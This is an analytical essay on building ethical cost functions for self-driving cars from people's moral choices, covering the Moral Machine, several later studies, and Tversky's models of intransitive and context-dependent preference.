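The range of the obstacles' values was half as large in the fast condition as in the slow one, but mistakes alone could explain most of the shrinkage. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of slow trials and 12 per cent of fast ones, presumably by pressing the wrong key. In the logit formula, these error rates correspond to utility gaps of about 3.5 and 2. The smaller range therefore does not show that participants cared half as much about the difference between a person and a traffic cone. The researchers accept that they cannot tell whether moral judgements also became less clear. They take the inconsistency as an argument for leaving such decisions to algorithms, which is reasonable if someone has first decided what the algorithm should do.

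### What the Moral Machine measured

The best-known data of this kind come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when a fatal accident is unavoidable. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, the visitor chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die in either case. The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, the number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving a given group required the car to swerve.

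The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, which means that visitors spared the young side in roughly three out of four dilemmas between young and old. The preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers were weaker. Respondents' own age, sex, education, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of these preferences, but never their direction.

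The figure of 0.49 is an average marginal component effect, which is the difference a factor makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over all the combinations of other factors in the survey. It is not a utility weight, because the same weight can produce very different average effects.

Suppose that youth adds 1 to the utility of saving someone. In a first survey, the two sides differ only in age. People save the young side 73 per cent of the time and the old side 27 per cent, so the average effect of youth is 0.46. In a second survey, one side, chosen at random, is also crossing legally, which adds 3. People now save the young side 98 per cent of the time when it is crossing legally and 12 per cent when the old side is. That is 55 per cent overall, so adding legality to the survey has reduced the average effect of youth to 0.10, although its weight is still 1.

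Average effects therefore describe choices in the mix of dilemmas that the website generated, which differs from the mix in real traffic. They also can't be added up like utilities, since two effects of 0.6 would sum to 1.2 and a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. They are well suited to summarising and comparing preferences, which is how Awad and colleagues use them when they group 130 countries into three clusters. But a planner that used 0.49 as the weight on youth in its cost function would be treating an average difference in probability as a utility weight.

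To obtain utility weights, researchers have to fit a choice model to individual decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model with 24 weights to each country's choices and then treats the countries as voters.

### Richer models of the same choices

A single set of weights for a whole population hides disagreement. Suppose half the population gives saving the young 2 more units of utility than the alternative, and the other half gives it 2 fewer. Each person follows their own view 88 per cent of the time, but together they save the young in half of all dilemmas. A pooled logit model would give youth a weight of zero, the same as if nobody cared about age.

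Fitting a separate model to each person would reveal the split, but 13 decisions are too few to estimate so many weights. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, use a hierarchical Bayesian model to get around this. They first translate the website's characters into 18 more abstract features, such as being old, female or a doctor. Each person i then has a vector of weights w_i, which the model treats as a draw from a normal distribution for that person's group:

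w_i ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The average w_group represents the group's norm. The matrix Σ describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights vary together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, one decision about an infant helps estimate both weights. When a person's own decisions provide little information, the estimate stays close to the group's average.

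Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on samples of between 4 and 128 respondents. They fitted it to each person's first eight decisions and used it to predict the other five. The predictions improved steadily as the sample grew, because each new respondent added information about the group. A version that fitted each respondent separately didn't improve. The hierarchical model also beat versions with one set of weights for everyone, so accounting for differences between people helped with prediction.

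In the same study, 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas for which the model predicted a nearly even split. The model had not used response times, so this is some independent evidence that utility gaps capture how hard a decision is.

The additive form is another limitation. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for what it leaves out, using 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their baseline model adds up a utility for each character saved, then subtracts one penalty if saving that group requires a swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network that could combine the same information in any way.

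With so much data, even the largest mismatches between a model and people's choices can be noise. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent made the equivalent choice. Adjusting the model to fit the first result would make it worse. The researchers therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions, which smooth out such noise, and added a feature wherever the two differed in a way that made psychological sense. They repeated this four times.

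| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Sum of character utilities only | 71.9% |
| Both (the baseline) | 75.6% |
| Baseline with all added features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a generous upper limit, because the researchers calculated it from the same decisions it predicts. The baseline comes within five points of it, which is good evidence that additive utility summarises these choices well on average, but the baseline can still fail badly in particular cases. In one type of dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. In the baseline, the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the extra value of the person. For one such dilemma,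 it predicted that 70 per cent would let the person die, but only 30 per cent did.

Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for the human side whenever the other side consists of animals. The score of saving a person then depends on who is on the other side, so an option no longer has a utility of its own. This is harmless with two options, but with three or more the pairwise scores may not form a transitive ordering, and a planner usually has many more than three.

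The researchers then tested three of the patterns in new experiments. When the choice was between a human and a dog, participants saved criminals at rates between 11 and 28 per cent lower than other people, including a homeless man. Children who crossed illegally lost less protection when they were alone than when an adult was with them, which makes sense if people hold the adult responsible. This result held in three of the four predicted cases. Finally, at crossings with no signal, participants treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but treated a man or a large person almost as a lawbreaker.

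The second pattern looks like a defensible moral distinction and the third looks like prejudice, but a statistical procedure can't distinguish them, because accounting for either one improves the fit.

### An ethical goal function from a Dutch campus

The Moral Machine's characters vary mostly in who they are, but weights on harm, responsibility and legality would be more useful for a car's cost function. Gros and colleagues set out to estimate these weights in a study published in December 2025. They call the result an ethical goal function, a utility function whose weights represent society's moral preferences.

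The theory behind it is augmented utilitarianism, which Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester proposed in 2019. Classical utilitarianism evaluates only consequences, whereas the augmented version also includes features of the action, such as whether it is legal, and of the agent, so that it can represent concerns from duty-based and virtue ethics. It is utilitarian in form because the car still maximises a number, but the theory doesn't prescribe what that number should include. People's judgements determine what it includes, and society is expected to revise this.

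The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and excluded two after attention checks. Most were students aged 18 to 24. Each participant saw 24 scenarios, drawn from a set of 30, and chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The descriptions covered six attributes, each with four levels: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, "fair innings" (how much of a full life the victim has already had), the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm.

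Every scenario in the main study was either critical, with a severe injury or a death in both options, or non-critical, with at most a minor injury in either. The designers avoided choices between a minor and a severe injury because they expected physical harm to outweigh every other factor, as it had in a pilot study. To match this split, the goal function has two stages. If only one action avoids severe harm, the car takes it. Otherwise, the car compares weighted sums, with one set of weights for critical situations and another for non-critical ones. The main study's data cannot test the first stage, because no scenario had severe harm in only one option.

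The table shows some of the estimated weights. The last two columns give each weight divided by the weight on a severe traffic violation, to remove the effect of noise.

| Attribute level | Critical | Non-critical | Critical, relative | Non-critical, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe traffic violation by the car | −1.87 | −0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim bears no responsibility | −1.90 | −0.72 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
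| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 | 0.32 | 1.01 |

Gros and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake, because its weight rises from 0.72 to 1.90. But they fitted the two models separately, and participants may have answered one kind of scenario more consistently than the other, so the raw weights may not be comparable. Measured relative to the weight of a traffic violation, responsibility still gains importance, but by about 40 per cent instead of 160. The relative weights also support their claim that environmental harm matters less in critical situations, and they show a larger drop than the raw weights do.

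The weights on physical harm are harder to accept. In critical scenarios, severe injury has a weight of +0.46 and death one of −0.70. Every action in these scenarios caused one or the other, so only the difference of 1.15 is informative, and the plus sign does not mean that participants liked severe injuries. A severe traffic violation lowers an action's utility by 1.87. Taken literally, these weights imply that the car should cause a death instead of a severe injury if that avoids a severe traffic violation. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, while only 13 per cent said the same of legality and 21 per cent said that legality should never count.

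This might be a real gap between what people say and what they choose, but the estimates are shaky. Thirteen pairs of coefficients in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical one had correlations above 0.8, a sign that the data could not properly separate their effects. For the predictive test, the researchers cut each model to about 14 parameters. The reduced models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but they were simpler than the models that produced the published weights.

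Participants also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real moral differences, and suggest mixed logit models or separate goal functions for subgroups. Some participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child. A sum with fixed weights cannot represent this interaction, which is close to the pattern Agrawal and colleagues found.

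The study was meant to show that a goal function can be estimated, and the researchers do not propose installing this one in cars. Their next step is to show people the function's decisions and the reasons for them, then revise it where people object. This would be part of a wider feedback loop that includes regulators, designers and experience on the road. The weights would need that correction, and the first thing to check is the rate at which they trade off deaths against traffic violations.

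### The Ethical Decision Head

Engineers can also train a neural network on the comparisons instead of estimating a table of weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works this way, people compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their answers, and the software then learns to maximise that reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to crashes. The paper's component would take over from the driving software when braking cannot prevent a collision, and choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right.

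The reward model uses the same logit formula as the studies above, but a network computes the utility from 40 numbers describing the scene, including speeds, passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and set aside 40 for testing. For each scenario, a set of rules specified the utilitarian answer, defined as the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two people with no training in ethics compared pairs of behaviours and chose the more ethical one in each pair.

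When the software learned from these comparisons, it gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the software directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the gap to the values of the two raters, who favoured staying on course or sacrificing the car's passengers over redirecting harm. In their view, the software learned ethics as people practise it.

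The trained software's choices may reflect a flaw in training rather than the raters' moral views. It sometimes swerved right but never left, and people have no moral reason to avoid one direction. Swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of all scenarios, so a program that always did so would have scored 50 per cent over the full set. The researchers also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human feedback, which casts doubt on the claim that it learned the raters' preferences faithfully. The accuracy figures can't show whether it did, because they measure agreement with the utilitarian answers and not with what the raters would have chosen.

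They also tested a Kantian version, for which the correct answer was always to stay on course. The software learned this, but they acknowledge that a program that ignored the scene would have done equally well. With two raters, the study cannot show what people in general prefer, and the researchers don't claim that it does. It does illustrate a practical drawback of the approach. An implausible weight on traffic violations is visible in a table, but someone had to count the decisions to discover the aversion to the left.

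### From what people choose to what a car may do

Even perfectly estimated weights would only describe people's preferences, and one objection is that the usual question format distorts those preferences. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in 2020 that the Moral Machine forces people to discriminate because every answer favours one side. When they added an option to treat both sides equally, they found wide support for it.

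Under the logit model, the distortion could be large. Suppose that 80 per cent of people want the car to ignore age and, when forced to choose, pick a side at random. The other 20 per cent always save the young. The young side then survives in 60 per cent of dilemmas, which gives an average effect of 0.20 and a utility weight of about 0.4. A planner with that weight would save the young every time, even though 80 per cent of people want the car to ignore age.

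Defenders of forced choice can argue that a car in a true dilemma has to do something, so it is worth knowing which way people lean. This argument holds for attributes that everyone agrees are relevant, such as the severity of an injury. It is much weaker for age or sex, because the car can give those attributes no weight and decide on other grounds or at random. The option of neither action in the Dutch study did not represent this alternative, because it meant that the car would do nothing. Participants chose it only 3.4 per cent of the time. An earlier list of attributes for that research had included a lottery between victims, but the experiment did not include it.

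Some regulators would rule out the disputed weights whatever people prefer. Awad and colleagues compare their results with the rules that Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life before animal life, in line with public preferences. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, so it conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues do not think that policymakers must follow the public on age, but they warn that a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car first kills children.

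The category model from the virtual-reality study satisfies the German rule because it gives every person the same value, and it lost almost no accuracy by doing so. The Dutch goal function violates the rule through its fair-innings term. Deleting that term might not be enough, because if people hold children less responsible for dangerous situations, age would still affect the ranking through the weight on responsibility. A designer who removes a prohibited attribute such as age should therefore check whether changing that attribute alone still changes the ranking.

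The philosopher John Harris objects that even if many people would prefer a car to kill one person rather than another, their preference does not make the killing permissible. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, put this objection in logical form and apply it to the hierarchical model of Moral Machine choices. Purely descriptive premises cannot validly imply a conclusion about what ought to be done. For example, the fact that few people are honest does not show that dishonesty is ethical. A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, but this premise is false because people often value things they shouldn't.

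Kim, Donaldson and Hooker add that the Moral Machine did not avoid the problem by leaving race out of its scenarios. If a culture values members of a minority less, a survey that omits race describes that culture inaccurately. Leaving race out was an ethical choice that the data could not have justified. They also distinguish two meanings of utility. In the logit model, utility is whatever explains people's choices, including their prejudices. For a utilitarian, it is something valuable in itself, such as happiness. A car that maximises utility in the logit model's sense is therefore not necessarily utilitarian.

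The logical point is correct, and better data would not answer it, but it refutes only the view that estimated weights are sufficient. Julian Savulescu and colleagues, and more recently Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), defend the more modest position that public preferences are one input among several. Ethical principles can then exclude some preferences, such as prejudiced ones, while the rest help to choose between policies that the principles allow. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker also use observation to establish whether a given case meets a principle's conditions.

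This division of labour suits a cost function, because principles can determine which attributes may have a weight and choice data can help set the sizes of those weights. Choice data would then be most useful for weights on which principles allow a range of answers, such as how much risk an occupant should accept to protect a pedestrian. The existing studies provide little evidence on these. The virtual-reality study left out the driver's own safety. The Moral Machine's dilemmas set passengers against pedestrians, but with certain deaths instead of risks. In the Dutch study, harm to the car's occupants was among the factors participants suggested adding.

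## Comparing options attribute by attribute: Tversky's choice rules

An ethical utility function needs an exchange rate between attributes such as a pedestrian's risk and a traffic offence. People often seem to decide without one. They compare two options one attribute at a time and may never add up the results. Amos Tversky formalised this idea as choice rules in 1969 and 1972. He meant the rules to describe how people choose, not how they should choose, and one of them can produce cyclic preferences.

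### A rule that ignores small differences

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who thinks intelligence is far more important than experience, but knows that intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, she hires the brighter one. Otherwise she treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Her rule is a lexicographic semiorder, a lexicographic rule with a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie.

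A car could apply the same rule to risk. Its planner could compare two options first by the pedestrian's risk and choose the lower one. If those risks differed by 0.05 or less, it would choose the option with the lower risk to the occupant.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Occupant's risk |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| y | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| z | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The pedestrian's risk differs by only 0.04 between x and y, so y beats x because it is safer for the occupant. For the same reason, z beats y. But the pedestrian's risk differs by 0.08 between x and z, which is above the threshold, so x beats z because it is safer for the pedestrian. Each manoeuvre loses to one of the others, and no utility function can represent this cycle. A weighted sum would rank the three x, y, z or z, y, x, depending on the weights, or give them all the same total of 0.22 if both risks count the same.

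The rule is attractive because the designer has to decide which attribute matters more and which differences are small enough to ignore, but not how much occupant risk is worth one unit of pedestrian risk.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky constructed five gambles to test whether people could be led into such cycles. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose and the prize fell.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
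|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to ignore those differences when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. He expected the same participants to prefer gamble e to gamble a, because the difference in chance between those two was obvious.

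He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, invited back the eight who had shown this pattern, and had them choose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. One participant chose a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85 per cent, c over d in 80 per cent and d over e in 85 per cent, but a over e in only 15 per cent. Six of the eight had a cycle of this kind, nearly always where Tversky had predicted it, and the departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five of them. When he explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

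In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept the 15 students whose first answers fitted his rule, estimated each student's threshold, and used it to design new applicant profiles. Cycles appeared in 30.7 per cent of the sets of three applicants. The semiorder predicted 30.2 per cent, and the best-fitting transitive account predicted 19.9 per cent.

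Tversky acknowledges that, because he selected both the people and the options, these results show that cycles can occur, not that they are common. The spacing of the options also mattered. Among 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning.

### The additive difference model

Thresholds are not the only source of cycles. In the same paper, Tversky proposes a more general model, in which someone prefers x to y if

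φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x on attribute i, and the function φᵢ determines how much a difference of a given size counts. An advantage for x counts as much in its favor as a disadvantage of the same size counts against it. If every φᵢ is a straight line, the model reduces to a weighted sum. If one φᵢ is zero for small differences and then jumps, the result is a lexicographic semiorder.

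Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, the model guarantees transitive preferences only if every φᵢ is linear. With two attributes, the two functions must be the same apart from a change of units. With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.

This matters for ethics because people naturally think about a choice in terms of what each person would gain or lose. Someone who believes that one large increase in risk is worse than several small ones with the same total might therefore square each difference.

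| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| R | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

Moving from P to Q raises the pedestrian's risk by 0.10 and the cyclist's by 0.20, and lowers the occupant's by 0.30. The squared increases add up to 0.05 and the squared decrease is 0.09, so Q is better. The same arithmetic makes R better than Q and P better than R. This person has ignored nothing and weighed everyone's interests by the same formula, yet her judgements form a cycle. If she squared the risks themselves instead of the differences, each manoeuvre would have its own score (0.10 for all three) and no cycle could arise.

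### Elimination by aspects

Tversky's 1972 rule, elimination by aspects, is for choosing from any number of options at once. It treats each option as a set of aspects, features that an option either has or lacks, such as staying in lane. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, drops every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, give the probability of choosing option i from a set C in a recursive form:

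P(i, C) = Σ (w_k / W) · P(i, C_k)

The sum runs over the aspects k that option i has and at least one other option in C lacks. The weight of aspect k is w_k, and W is the total weight of the aspects that distinguish between options in C. C_k is the set of options that remain when the chooser picks k. Once only option i is left, its probability is 1.

Suppose a car can brake or make one of two swerves that end a few centimetres apart. Only braking keeps the car in its lane, and both swerves take it out of the pedestrian's path. These two aspects have equal weight, and whatever distinguishes the swerves has almost none. Half the time, the chooser picks staying in lane, which eliminates both swerves. Otherwise the chooser picks leaving the pedestrian's path, which eliminates braking and leaves the two swerves equally likely. Braking therefore has a probability of 1/2 and each swerve about 1/4.

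A logit model that gives all three the same utility would assign each a probability of 1/3, so listing a swerve twice would raise the probability of swerving from 1/2 to 2/3. With nine near-identical swerves, the probability of braking would fall to 1/10. A planner that generates hundreds of candidates will produce many near-duplicates, which is a reason not to apply logit probabilities to a raw list of trajectories. The problem does not arise if the planner executes the candidate with the best score.

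Duplicates can also change which option is the most popular. If the swerves' shared aspect has a weight of 1.1 instead of 1, people choose a single swerve over braking 52 per cent of the time. With two swerves, each gets 26 per cent and braking becomes the most popular option with 48 per cent. Kohli and Jedidi give Gérard Debreu's example from 1960, in which a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony divides the choices of people who prefer the symphony to a Debussy suite.

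This can happen without any change in anyone's moral ranking. Tversky, as quoted by Kohli and Jedidi, thought of each sequence of aspects as a state of mind that leads to one definite choice, and of the probabilities as variation between states of mind. Kohli and Jedidi show that elimination by aspects is equivalent to a strict lexicographic rule in which people draw a new order of aspects for each choice. Each order gives transitive preferences, so a person's preferences at any given moment are never cyclic, as they can be under the semiorder.

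It can still choose badly. In the earlier example, the car can brake in lane (A), swerve to the barrier (B) or cross a solid line (C). Suppose four aspects have equal weight:

- The pedestrian's risk is at most 0.10 (B and C).
- The occupant's risk is at most 0.10 (A and C).
- The manoeuvre is lawful (A and B).
- The cyclist is in no danger (A and B).

C survives the first round only if the chooser picks one of the first two aspects, which happens half the time. In the second round, C has one distinguishing aspect against its rival's two, so it wins a third of the time. Its overall probability is therefore 1/6, while A and B have 5/12 each, although C has the lowest total risk. Braking exceeds the pedestrian limit by a wide margin, with a risk of 0.30, but the size of the margin does not affect the result. The last two aspects belong to the same manoeuvres, so they count against C twice.

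This could well describe a population's choices accurately, but a car that followed the rule would decide at random whether obeying the law or protecting the pedestrian came first. Choosing at random between two people with equal claims may be fair, but it is hard to see why anyone's safety should depend on a random choice between principles. Designers can keep the elimination process and fix the order in which attributes are considered. The Munich planner's risk cap and the first stage of the Dutch goal function both work roughly this way.

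### When a third option changes the comparison

With an ethical utility function, adding a third manoeuvre never changes how the first two compare, because their utilities stay the same. Human choices often do show menu dependence, meaning that the comparison between two options changes with the other options available. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues discuss three forms widely studied in psychology, economics and marketing in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*. In the similarity effect, a new option takes support mainly from the one it most resembles, as the second swerve did. In the compromise effect, an option gains support when a new option places it between two extremes. In the asymmetric dominance effect, an option gains support when the new option is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival.

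Simonson and Tversky explain the last two effects by extremeness aversion and trade-off contrast. Under extremeness aversion, people find an option more attractive when it is intermediate than when it is extreme, so adding z to a choice between x and y would make y more attractive. Under trade-off contrast, people judge a trade-off by comparing it with the others available. Moving from x to y adds 0.04 to the pedestrian's risk and takes 0.04 off the occupant's, which looks better if another manoeuvre adds the same 0.04 but takes off only 0.01. Their later paper, *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993), is one of several studies to find that people favour the middle option. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend later showed that a single network model of the decision process can produce all three effects, with weighted additive utility as a special case.

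Most of this research concerns consumer goods, but in *Trolley problems in context*, Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) looked for the same effects in moral judgement. They gave each of 168 students a trolley problem with one of five sets of options. Doing nothing killed five people, pushing a man off a bridge killed one, and diverting the trolley with a switch killed either two or four. The students rated their approval of each option from −3 to +3. The table shows the average ratings.

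| Options | Push | Switch | Do nothing | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, nothing | −0.70 | | 0.19 | 43 |
| Switch (2 die), nothing | | 1.07 | −0.40 | 42 |
| Switch (4 die), nothing | | 0.42 | 0.37 | 19 |
| Push, switch (2 die), nothing | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 | 43 |
| Push, switch (4 die), nothing | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 | 21 |

When the researchers added a switch that kills two people, a death toll closer to that of pushing, approval of pushing fell. When they instead added a switch that kills four, closer to the toll of doing nothing, approval of doing nothing fell, and pushing rated higher than doing nothing. (The paper's text places this reversal in the set with the two-death switch, but its table of averages shows it in the set with the four-death switch.) Shallow and colleagues conclude that moral judgements show a similarity effect. Context affected even the rule against pushing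 people off bridges, which they had thought might be immune.

The evidence for this reversal is fairly thin. It comes from 21 students, who rated the options instead of choosing between them. The paper gives a p-value of 0.026 for the key interaction, but the reported F statistic implies twice that, about 0.052, which falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. A much larger effect is that 79 per cent approved of the switch that kills two when the only alternative was to do nothing, but only 23 per cent did when they could also push.

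Shallow and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser (2010), in which people did make choices. Fewer people diverted the trolley when there were two identical side tracks with one person on each than when there was only one such track. If that result is sound, elimination by aspects cannot explain it, because under any random utility model a new option can only take support away from the existing ones, and here more people chose to do nothing when the second track was added.

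The large surveys of crash dilemmas offer only two outcomes at a time. Weights that predict these pairwise choices well may not predict what the same people would approve of when a vehicle has more than two possible manoeuvres.

People's answers may depend on the menu of options, but that does not show that a car's ranking should. A new option can change which actions are permissible. Shallow and colleagues mention a case of John Mikhail's in which a second, empty side track makes it impermissible to divert the trolley towards the person. An ordinary utility function can handle this case, because diverting the trolley towards one person is still better than letting five die, but is no longer the best option. It is much harder to find a good moral reason why adding a manoeuvre that nobody would choose should reverse the order of two others.

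### Taboo trade-offs

Another departure from plain addition concerns which attributes people are willing to exchange. Psychologists call a trade-off taboo when it gives up something sacred, such as a life, for something secular, such as money. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, add this to a logit model by giving a proposal a fixed penalty whenever it makes such an exchange:

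V = Σ βₘ xₘ + τ · I

The xₘ are changes from the status quo and the βₘ are their weights. The indicator I equals 1 if the proposal worsens at least one sacred attribute and improves at least one secular one, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative. It applies in one direction only, since spending money to save lives breaks no taboo.

In the study, 99 Dutch car commuters each supported or opposed 16 transport schemes. Every scheme raised or lowered vehicle tax by 300 euros a year, travel time by 20 minutes a working day, serious injuries by 100 a year nationally, and deaths by 5 a year. Nine of the schemes involved a taboo trade-off. The estimated weights for an increase were −1.05 for tax, −0.57 for time, −1.01 for injuries and −0.69 for deaths, with the opposite sign for a decrease. The penalty for a taboo trade-off was −0.44, and the status quo had a utility of 0.63.

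For the scheme that lowers tax and travel time but raises injuries and deaths, the four effects nearly cancel out, at 1.05 + 0.57 − 1.01 − 0.69 = −0.08, and the penalty lowers the total to −0.52. This is 1.15 below the status quo, so the model predicts 24 per cent support. With the same weights and no penalty, it would predict 33 per cent, while actual support was 29 per cent.

In this basic model, the penalty is significant at the 5 per cent level only on a one-tailed test, and it hardly improves the fit. The evidence is stronger when the model lets the penalty vary between people, but the estimates look odd. With a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53, the penalty would be positive for about a third of people, who would like a proposal more because it traded lives for money or time. It seems more likely that the term also captures something else. Chorus and colleagues call the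 model descriptive and say others need to replicate the result.

In an autonomous vehicle, a taboo penalty would discourage the planner from trading a pedestrian's safety for comfort or journey time, but would not forbid it. The penalty is awkward to use, though, because it is the same whether the extra risk is one in a million or one in ten. It also requires a fixed status quo, which a moving car lacks, unlike a survey about transport policy.

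If the planner instead applies the penalty to each pair of manoeuvres, cycles can occur again. Suppose y is slightly faster and riskier than x, z is slightly faster and riskier than y, and each step gains 0.3 more from speed than it loses from risk. With a penalty of 0.44, neither step is worth taking, so x beats y and y beats z. But going straight from x to z has a net gain of 0.6 and incurs the penalty only once, so z beats x. Chorus and colleagues leave the connection between their model and transitivity to future work.

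The taboo may also be unstable. Philip Tetlock surveyed people about a plan to spend less on cleaning up a hazardous waste site, which would save 200 lives instead of 400 and free 100 million dollars for tax cuts and debt reduction. Between 35 and 72 per cent of respondents agreed, depending on how Tetlock framed the question. If a designer estimated a penalty from such answers, it would reflect the question's wording as well as the respondents' moral views.

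### Testing for transitivity

People do not answer the same question the same way every time, so a single inconsistent answer is weak evidence about whether their preferences are transitive. Tversky counted x as preferred to y if a person chose x over y more than half the time, and then checked whether these majority preferences formed a cycle. Researchers call the absence of such cycles weak stochastic transitivity, or the weak utility model.

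A person can fail this test without ever having held cyclic preferences. Suppose someone has three moods, each equally frequent. In the first she ranks the manoeuvres z, y, x from best to worst, in the second y, x, z, and in the third x, z, y. She prefers y to x in two moods out of three, z to y in two, and x to z in two. Her majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although her ranking in each mood is transitive.

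The general random utility model allows for such changes. It asks only whether some mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed choice rates. With three options, a mixture exists if and only if

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

holds for every way of assigning the three labels. Neither test implies the other. Someone who always chooses x over y and y over z, but x over z only half the time, has no majority cycle. Yet she fails the mixture test, because every transitive ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z.

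The mixture test weakens Tversky's evidence from the participant described above. Any transitive ranking that puts e above a must reverse at least one of the four steps between them. The participant reversed those steps in 25, 15, 20 and 15 per cent of trials, so under a mixture of transitive rankings, e would be chosen at most 75 per cent of the time. It was chosen 85 per cent of the time, but that is 17 trials out of 20 against a limit of 15, and chance could easily account for the difference.

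Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamine his data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is still lacking.

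The same seems to be true of moral preferences. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues tested 28 people, and everyone's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the mixture model. A stricter model, with one ranking and few errors, performed poorly. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, likewise argue that people balance conflicting moral values coherently. These results give some support to fitting a utility function to moral choices. They also suggest that a single ranking per person is too rigid, since people may be unsure which ranking they hold.

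In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model which of two minor wrongs was worse, with each wrong violating a different moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty. The seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of wrongs of decreasing severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model and 60 sets across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output distribution rather than estimating it from repeated trials.

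| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking that agrees with every pair at least half the time | 36 |
| High certainty | One ranking that agrees with every pair at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| Random utility | A mixture of transitive rankings that reproduces the probabilities | 13 |

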